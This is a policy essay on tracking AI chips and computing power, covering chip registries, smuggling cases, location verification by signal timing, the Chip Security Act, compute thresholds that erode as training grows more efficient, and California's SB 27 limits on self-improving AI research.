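Very few firms make advanced AI chips or the memory and machines they require. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that these chips use, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. With these firms' cooperation, a government could count nearly every new AI chip before anyone used it.

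A chip registry would record each chip's identity, owner and location, as a vehicle registry does for cars. The record would begin at the factory and follow the chip through testing and packaging to a known data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten would also bar transfers to unmonitored sites by default, and halt production at any factory whose output nobody can track. They expect these measures to be technically sufficient for now, because a secret factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build. They do not address the legal and commercial obstacles, which would be considerable.

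The small number of suppliers also makes it possible to cross-check the registry. Suppose a certain chip needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and the memory makers shipped six million stacks for it last year, enough for a million chips. If the registry lists only 950,000, the remaining memory may be spare or defective, or it may have gone into 50,000 unregistered chips.

Keeping the registry accurate is harder once the chips are on the market. In an interview with Tavenner for *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that chip designers often sell through intermediaries, such as server makers, distributors and resellers, and that each sale is an opportunity to divert the chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) has proposed that the US government require notice of every export, re-export and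 change of ownership, which would supply much of the information a registry needs.

Even a complete chip registry may name the wrong owners. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, which a registry could have recorded as the owners. The registrar therefore has to investigate buyers as well as count chips, and needs a way to check where the chips end up.

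### How many chips go missing

Smuggling cases are the best evidence of how well anyone tracks AI chips today. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) cites reports from six news outlets suggesting that smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024. One smuggler reportedly handled an order for servers containing 2,400 H100s, priced at $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. Singaporean authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million.

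Smuggled chips go to Russia as well as China. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

More recent cases are larger. American prosecutors have indicted several employees of the server maker Supermicro, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China, according to the research group Epoch AI. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China, including through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined who owns a company that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny.

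Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was as fast as an H100, together they could do 15 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each lasting a little over three months. However, the chips are presumably spread among many buyers.

Any such estimate has to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The true total is twice the known amount if investigators have discovered half of the trade, and ten times the known amount if they have discovered a tenth. Feldgoise thinks nobody can yet say which is closer to the truth.

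Most of these buyers are evading export controls and have no AI safety regulator to hide from. But a developer that wanted chips for a secret data centre could use the same suppliers.

### Locating a chip by timing a signal

Location verification means checking that a chip is where its owner says it is. In the leading method, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took. Because no signal can travel faster than light, that time limits how far away the chip can be.

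Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to make the journey twice. If the reply arrives after t milliseconds, the chip's distance d from the server is at most

d = 200 × t / 2 = 100t km.

A round trip of 1 millisecond therefore puts the chip within about 100 km. (Some links are faster than ordinary fibre. A strict limit would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 150 km.)

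Suppose a company in Singapore has bought 5,000 chips. If they all reply to a server in Singapore within a millisecond, they cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. The method is less conclusive near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so if a chip took 2 milliseconds to reply to a server there, it could be on either side of the border. More servers help, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

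Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a quick reply lets officials rule out a distant location for the chip. A slow reply is much less conclusive because it may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. Ordinary delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so they cause false alarms for honest owners but don't help smugglers.

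GPS would be more precise, but its signals are too weak to reach inside data centres and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* judged that timed signals would be harder to fake and precise enough to help enforce export controls. It estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

Even an accurate location reading doesn't show who is using a chip, and a company in China can rent chips in another country over the internet. It doesn't show what the chip is doing either, so a chip in the right building might still be training an undeclared model. A chip that is switched off or disconnected will not reply.

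The reply also proves only that the chip's key is nearby. Someone with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key, which would then no longer prove where the chip was. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by its physical peculiarities instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

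### CSET's assessment

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares timed signals with other ways of locating chips. It judges each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Roughly, this means a regulator can confirm the result, locate the chip closely enough, trust that nobody has tampered with the check, and repeat it when necessary.

Only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. CSET also considered asking owners to mail chips in, inspecting them by video, using inventory software, and locating them by GPS or by the networks they connect to. All of these fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

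CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals. An inspector has to travel to every site, while a server can query a million chips automatically. CSET still recommends inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

It describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial", which sounds like more than the $1 million that IAPS estimated. The two estimates may cover different things. The software is probably cheap, but a worldwide network of servers and staff to investigate the results would cost a good deal more.

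CSET expects location verification to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks policymakers have paid too little attention to its limitations. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's estimate that timed signals can locate a chip to within about 20 miles (32 km) at best. They cannot reliably distinguish nearby data centres.

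Investigators would also face many false alarms. Suppose a country has exported a million chips, of which smugglers have diverted 20,000. If the system flags 90% of the diverted chips, and also 3% of the others because they are under repair or offline, it will produce 18,000 genuine alarms and 29,400 false ones. Investigating each chip separately would be impractical. But smugglers tend to move chips in large batches, so 2,400 flagged chips from one reseller are much more suspicious than 2,400 scattered among a hundred owners. A registry that records who sold each chip would let investigators find these clusters.

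CSET would make one body responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be and checking that it is there, even after the chip has changed owners several times. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, or the chip designers, or a trusted third party. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This seems wise, because a chip designer that ran them would have to report its own customers. In the Gujarat trial, private auditors who depended on the companies they checked underreported those companies' pollution.

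CSET also advises BIS to let companies choose their own method at first and to decide after a trial period whether to impose one. The trial would produce evidence about which methods work. But a smuggler's front company would choose whichever permitted method was easiest to fool, so BIS would have to exclude weak methods from the start.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require location checks on AI chips that leave the United States. Representative Bill Huizenga offered it in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Negotiators may have changed some details since.

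The June text does not require any particular technology. The Secretary of Commerce could accept:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from a company with its headquarters in the United States, one of its subsidiaries, or another organisation that the Secretary considers reliable;
- timed signals to a trusted server;
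- any other method, or combination of methods, that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so a little-known reseller in a smuggling hub might face stricter checks than a large American cloud company.

| Time after the Act becomes law | What the Secretary must do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the methods planned |
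| 270 days | Publish proposed regulations |
| 1 year | Issue a final rule and require a security mechanism for exported chips |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more years | Assess whether the mechanisms need improving |

If an assessment found that better mechanisms were appropriate, the Secretary would have up to two more years to require them. At the smuggling rate Tavenner cites, about 225,000 chips would reach China in the first year alone. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) shows that legislators extended the main deadline from 180 days in an earlier version to a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the deadlines are maximums and urges the Commerce Department to move much faster.

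Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that the bill's audits are "periodic" when they should be random. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The objection seems right, and the Secretary could meet it by requiring short-notice visits in the regulations.

The bill would also let the Secretary keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information. That would be a large step towards an official chip registry. But the Secretary would not have to create the record, and the final rule would not have to require anyone to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be.

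The bill exempts chips inside the United States, which is its most serious gap for monitoring AI developers. It would not help a regulator who suspected an American company of running a secret data centre in Texas. State laws on frontier AI, which rely on safety plans and incident reports, do not fill this gap. The bill's main requirement also appears to apply when a chip is exported or changes hands, so it would do less about chips already abroad.

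The Act's prospects improved quickly in late 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, had indicated that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include it. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the Act and related measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated text, published on 8 December, included the Act, and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. As of 9 December, the bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

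### The industry's objections

Opponents of the Act have argued that tracking is not feasible. Hoefer (May 2025) wrote in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that it was not yet a viable solution. This argument has become difficult to maintain. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's backers, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically doable, while the industry was publicly opposing the bill.

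On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would impose location checks itself. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will require "neoclouds" (companies whose business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

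Nvidia's system is still limited. Voltgrid News reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips, and that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin. The system relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips. Voltgrid News also cites a warning in Tech Times that a well-resourced adversary could fake a chip's location. Nvidia runs the system itself, although CSET advised using a third party. So tracking is feasible for new chips with cooperative owners, but nobody has yet shown that it works against a capable smuggler.

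Another objection is that location checks would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that the required features could compromise the systems that depend on the chips. Nvidia has campaigned against "backdoors" and "kill switches", hidden ways to get into a chip or turn it off remotely.

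CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill expressly does not require kill switches. The June text also says that it does not direct the Secretary to require physical changes to hardware for location checks, or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The CAIS Action Fund notes that owners of data centres with no internet connection could use on-site audits instead.

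A chip can respond to a timed signal without giving anyone access to the customer's data, so the location check is not a backdoor in the usual sense. But the added software could have bugs, and a central list of the world's AI chips and their locations would be very useful to spies and thieves. Whoever keeps the list would need to protect it about as carefully as developers protect their model weights.

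The industry also fears losing sales. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the chip provisions would harm American chip companies, and CSIS sees a risk that they would weaken foreign customers' trust. A foreign government might well dislike an American agency keeping a map of its data centres.

The number of sales lost to tracking would depend on whether customers have a good alternative. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips, although developers there had strong reasons to avoid depending on American ones. Chinese chips may have become more competitive since. The bill allows for this by requiring a yearly assessment of foreign chips. It would also let the Secretary waive its requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security,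 and if other export controls could not solve the problem. The Secretary would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. With those safeguards, the risk of lost sales seems to justify watching the market closely but not leaving exported chips untracked.

### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Registries and location checks work best for chips that are still to be made, but many millions are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a catalogue of data centres by Epoch AI, which used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 15%. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and relied on public sources, so a government that could demand records ought to find many more.

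It did much better at identifying owners, tracing 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. At the lower end, 300,000 chips as fast as an H100 could supply ten secret data centres, each able to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in just over three months.

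A regulator that knows who owns a chip may still not know where the chip is, but it can ask the owner. Physical searches matter most for chips with no known owner.

A large data centre is hard to hide from satellites because its chips produce so much heat that it needs rows of cooling equipment, usually outdoors or on the roof. This equipment distinguishes it from a warehouse. Satellites can reliably detect facilities that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Electricity records can also help, because AI chips in constant use draw a lot of power day and night, while many factories and offices use less outside working hours. Deliberate concealment would make detection harder by either method.

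### Why detection fails first

The 10-megawatt limit is low enough to find the sites where companies train their largest models, which use many times that much power. But a regulator enforcing a fixed compute threshold may also need to find smaller sites. A developer could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a year on about 8,000 H100s, which use roughly 8 megawatts. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same time would take about 800 H100s, and the whole site would use less than a megawatt, about as much as a big office building. Newer chips do more work for the same amount of electricity, so the sites could use even less power.

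More buildings could contain a small data centre than a large one. Suppose a country has 500 buildings that use more than 10 megawatts and 20,000 that use more than 1 megawatt, and that a satellite survey wrongly flags 2% of ordinary buildings as data centres. A search above 10 megawatts would produce about 10 false alarms, which inspectors could clear up in a couple of weeks. A search above 1 megawatt would produce about 400. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and attract less attention, so there are fewer documents and witnesses to help correct the survey's mistakes.

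Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the other two problems, escape and uncontrolled acquisition, remain manageable for longer. Inspectors can observe each chip in a monitored facility of any size, and a registry can track each chip from the factory. A lower threshold makes both measures more expensive, because the rules cover more organisations, and it makes small thefts in transit more important. Secret chip factories might become possible one day, but they would be larger and easier to find than the data centres they supplied.

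Their argument assumes that inspectors can tell what monitored chips are doing, with a complete shutdown as the last resort if they cannot. This is optimistic, since most of the technical methods are still in development and a shutdown would be extremely costly. Their ranking still seems right, because engineers can improve the monitoring of a known building, but it is hard to see what would make a small hidden one stand out.

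Governments should therefore start registering chips well before they need the registry, because a chip that goes unregistered now will be hard to find later. Part of this problem will go away with time. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year, today's unregistered chips would fall to a sixteenth of their current share after four years, and many would have broken down. But if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, old chips will become more useful to someone hiding them.

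### Training spread over many sites

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that a developer could also spread training over many small sites, though the cost rises steeply with scale. Satellites and electricity meters might show nothing unusual at any site, so regulators need countermeasures that do not depend on a building's size.

Regulators could change which computers a developer has to register. Proposed rules often define a reportable cluster by how many operations it can perform per second. But a site's memory also matters, because it limits how large a model the site can help to train. Rahman recommends that regulators set a threshold for each and require registration of any cluster that exceeds either one. Thresholds low enough to catch small sites would also cover some universities and hospitals, but registration need not involve much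 more than a short form once a year.

Registration also makes a violation easier to prove. Rahman notes that even if a regulator found one of the sites, it might be unable to show that the site was part of a larger training run. If the law requires registration, the regulator only has to show that the site is an unregistered cluster above the limit.

Purchase records are another good source of evidence, because splitting a cluster among many buildings does not reduce the number of chips it needs. At $50,000 each, the price in the smuggling case that CNAS described, 8,000 H100s would cost $400 million. An auditor could compare a company's total spending on hardware with the cost of the hardware it has declared. If the company had spent $10 billion and its declared hardware had cost $9 billion, it would have to explain the remaining $1 billion, enough to buy 20,000 chips at that price.

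A dishonest company might make its purchases through other firms. The regulator could look for these firms by combining the chip registry with company records and searching for small buyers that share a director, an address or a source of money. Kondi's work shows how much outsiders can learn from such records without legal powers, and a regulator could also demand bank statements and delivery documents. Inspectors could use unexplained gaps to decide where to go, though the gaps would not prove a violation.

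Spreading out the work also means more people are likely to know about it, since every site needs someone to install and repair the machines. If 100 people knew about a secret project and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 87%.

Many of the people working on an undeclared cluster would not know what the machines were for, and they would need legal protection if they did speak up. Requiring every large cluster to display its registration number could help with the first problem, because a technician could notice a missing number without knowing what the machines were for.

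## Keeping the rules effective as AI methods improve

A regulator that registers large clusters has to set a minimum size, and most frontier AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a specified amount of computing. Both thresholds go out of date because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

### How a compute threshold decays

If training becomes r times more efficient each year, a model that takes C operations to train today will take C / r^t operations in t years. The requirement falls tenfold when r^t = 10, which happens after

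t = ln 10 / ln r years.

If training efficiency triples each year, the compute needed to train a given model falls tenfold in t = 2.303 / 1.099 ≈ 2.1 years. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP when legislators chose the threshold needs only 10^25 about 25 months later, so a company can train an equally able model without coming under the law. After another 25 months, the model needs 10^24 FLOP, which about 80 H100s could supply in a year.

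Nobody knows exactly how fast AI methods are improving. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which compares published estimates, cites one based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates a roughly threefold yearly gain, but it measures the cost of running finished models, which need not fall at the same rate as the cost of training them.

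Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold gain a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least computing. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest, a gain of 1.6 times a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

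| Estimate | Gain per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6× | 4.9 years |
| 231 language models | 2.7× | 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1 year |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 60× | 7 months |

The lowest figure leaves out improvements in training data, which a regulator needs to count because they reduce the computing a company needs, whether or not they are called algorithmic progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on each combination of yearly public datasets and yearly training recipes from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9 times a year. However, their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of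 the American threshold, and frontier models may behave differently.

The highest figure is also open to doubt. Epoch AI warns that trend lines of this kind often rest on a few models, and that some have implied 30,000-fold gains per year.

Some improvements also help mainly in large training runs, as Davidson (2026) discusses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer (the design behind modern language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Gains measured on the largest models may therefore overstate how quickly small runs catch up. But researchers may have favoured such methods because their computing power kept growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that a lasting shortage of computing power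 might lead them to get more out of small runs. In that case, a strict compute limit would lose its effect sooner, because it would push researchers to make the runs it allows more efficient.

AI's help with research may also be speeding up efficiency gains. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency gains also doubled in speed, each year would bring two years' worth, so a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold and the threshold would be ten times too high after about 13 months. Threefold is a reasonable assumption for a worked example, but legislators should write rules that would still work if efficiency improved tenfold a year.

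### What counts towards the total

A threshold also depends on which computing the law counts. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it with reinforcement learning and other methods. These later stages now account for much of a model's ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

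Total training computing can fall while ability rises. OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later training of a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Epoch AI did not expect this to happen again with GPT-6. It is unsettled how much computing should go to the later stages. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the models grew from 50 million to 680 million parameters, but those are tiny models.

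The FRONTIER Act handles this fairly well. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, but it does not count inference. Many models give better answers when they run for longer, so a developer can get more out of a model without adding to its training total. The world's capacity for running models is also growing quickly. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that inference capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

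The bill's definition also leaves room for argument about work that contributes to a model indirectly. Imagine a developer that uses:

- 6 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining;
- 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning;
- 3 × 10^25 on training a "teacher", a separate model whose answers the new model learns from;
- 1 × 10^25 on versions that it abandons.

The project takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in all, which is above the threshold. But the bill mentions only the kinds of computing in the first two items, which come to 8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer could argue that the law does not apply.

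DeepSeek, for example, reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop, but that figure left out the cost of R1, a more powerful model that had served as V3's teacher (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*).

They recommend counting everything a developer spends on a project, including on teacher models and abandoned versions. A developer could leave out open models and datasets released by others, but not those it had released itself in the previous six months or so. Otherwise it could publish a half-trained model, download it again and start counting from zero. They would also exempt work that only reduces risks to society, so that nobody skips a safety test to stay below the threshold. Developers could use reasonable estimates, but would have to justify them in an itemised report that an auditor can check.

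The safety exemption would be hard to police because training that makes a model safer often also makes it a better product. Casper and colleagues would require the developer to show that exempt work adds no capability. They also admit that it is unclear how to count basic research, which may benefit many models.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, prefers to count only the training run that produced the final model. That is simpler, but it gives developers a reason to shift work into whatever isn't counted. A broad count that leaves plenty of room for estimates seems better, especially for companies far below the threshold, which could show this with a rough calculation.

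### Raising and lowering thresholds

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review its thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary must aim to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, leave out those that don't, and take account of advances in efficiency. But the bill allows the Under Secretary only to raise the thresholds. If a review found that companies could now train a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the Under Secretary could not lower the 10^26 threshold to cover it, and Congress would have to amend the law.

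There is a case for raising thresholds. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, the largest training runs will be 25 times bigger in two years, and a model trained with 10^26 FLOP may be an ordinary product, well behind the leaders. Its maker would still have the bill's reporting duties. Meeting them would take a small firm time and money, and the regulator might learn very little about catastrophic risk from the reports.

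Whether Congress should raise or lower the threshold depends on what it is for. If AI methods become three times as efficient each year, Congress would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 1.1 × 10^25 over two years to keep covering models of the same ability. To keep covering only the leaders, Congress would have to raise it to 2.5 × 10^27 over the same period. Following the leaders makes sense if society learns to cope with each generation of models before the next one arrives. That may be true of fraud or ordinary hacking, but help with a biological weapon could be as dangerous from a cheap model in 2029 as from an expensive one in 2026.

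The regulator should therefore be able to move the threshold both ways. The bill already spares small firms from its audits and assessments, which apply only to companies with large revenues and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development. California's AB 1 similarly combines a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a spending test for embedded evaluators. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, 10^25 FLOP in early 2028 will train a model about as capable as 10^26 FLOP could when SB 53 took effect, so AB 1 would restore the original threshold's effect for a while before its own threshold also began to weaken.

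Developers also need to know the rules in advance, because they order chips and plan training runs many months ahead. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and would apply only to duties that arise later. Casper and colleagues would have officials revisit thresholds every three or six months, which would keep up with the technology but leave companies unsure of future thresholds. A law could provide both regular updates and advance notice by setting a default schedule, such as cutting the threshold to a third of its level each year, and letting the regulator depart from it if it gives reasons and six months' notice. The schedule would sometimes be wrong, but companies could plan around it, and the threshold would keep changing even if the regulator were short of staff or under political pressure not to act.

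Evaluators' methods go out of date as well. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO with obsolete methods would lose its licence, and panels of experts on particular risks could advise on such decisions. This threat gives an IVO a reason to keep improving its tests, but also a reason not to report when one stops working. Revocation could also be too drastic to use. If four IVOs relied on the same test and new models learned to recognise it, all four would be due to lose their licences at once. Revoking them would leave the largest developers with nobody to assess them, so the Under Secretary would probably not do it. A rule that gave IVOs, say, 90 days to replace an obsolete test, and revoked their licences only if they missed the deadline, would be easier to enforce.

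### Other triggers

A law can use cost as well as computing to trigger its rules. Casper and colleagues recommend a separate trigger for each, because developers can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can save money by replacing human-written data with model-generated data, which takes much more computing to produce.

| Trigger | Main advantage | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training computing | The developer can estimate it before training | More efficient training puts dangerous models below it |
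| Spending | Company accounts already record much of it | Dangerous models become cheaper to make |
| Size of the developer | Spares small firms | A small firm may train a dangerous model |
| Measured capability | Closest to the actual risk | Tests go out of date, and results come after some of the training |

The most discussed measure of capability at the moment is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the model always gives the correct token a probability of one in ten, the loss is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If that probability rises to one in five, the loss falls to about 1.6.

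*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a compute threshold, such a limit would stay effective as training methods became more efficient, because a better model would be closer to the limit even if it took no more compute to train. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is unsure that loss is exactly the right measure but prefers it to compute alone for this reason.

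A limit on loss also has problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as about equal. According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which is harder to align with what people want, and that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

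Loss figures can be hard to interpret, too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. One possible explanation is that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Another, which gw (2026) argues for in the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then collected all the delayed gains at once. A regulator would react very differently to these explanations but couldn't tell from the curve alone which is right. OpenAI also measured the loss on text from its own codebase, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement or usefully compare it with a rival's figures. To apply the same limit to every developer, a regulator would need to test their models on the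 same text, and none of them could have trained on it.

Capability measures are therefore better for deciding how closely to examine a company than for deciding whether the law applies to it. Thresholds for computing power and spending can determine in advance whether the law applies. A surprising capability result can then justify extra scrutiny, or extend the law to a model that fell below those thresholds.

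### California's SB 27

A legislature could also limit the research that makes thresholds outdated. On 7 December 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build better AI systems, which then do that research even faster.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains the bill's two main limits. Both would begin on 1 April 2027 and apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

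The first is a cap on the share of a company's computing that it may use for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The other is a delay after the last change to a model's weights, during which the company could train the model, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate research. With a three-month delay, for example, the company could not use a model finished in January to automate research until April. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the delay blank.

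From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of computing for safety. Mowshowitz thinks this could extend to absolute limits on capability. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Developers would publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, their computing use and surveys of how much AI speeds up their staff.

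The new session includes a more restrictive proposal than the bill. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

Supporters argue that companies cannot slow down alone. Becker says a "race dynamic" is overtaking safety checks, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, says companies neglect even basic precautions for fear of falling behind (both reported in White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A common limit would reduce that fear among the companies it covers. Mowshowitz endorses the bill but would not have a year earlier, because the state might implement it badly or too aggressively. He now accepts that risk because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. He also reports that one OpenAI employee supports the bill, while another,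 known as Roon, worries about fractional caps on computing but supports other provisions.

There is good reason to worry about those caps, because a fixed share of a growing total also grows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the pace of progress as proportional to (xK)^ε, where K is total computing and x is the share used for research. It assumes that K doubles every six months and that ε is one half. Cutting the share from 40% to 20% would then reduce the pace to

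√(0.20 / 0.40) ≈ 71%

of what it would otherwise be. But six months later, the company would have as much research computing as before the cap. To hold it steady, the Office of Emergency Services would have to halve the cap every six months, from 20% to 10% to 5% within a year. Quarterly adjustments would make this possible, though each cut would be a political fight.

Limiting research to a share of a company's computing also favours companies with many customers. At 20%, a company with a million chips could use 200,000 for research, while a rival with 300,000 could use only 60,000. A limit on the absolute amount of research computing would avoid this but would be harsher on the largest companies.

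### Weak points in the bill

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and have advised one of its co-sponsors, which makes their list of the bill's faults more persuasive. They estimate that it might gain a year or so, and call even that quite optimistic.

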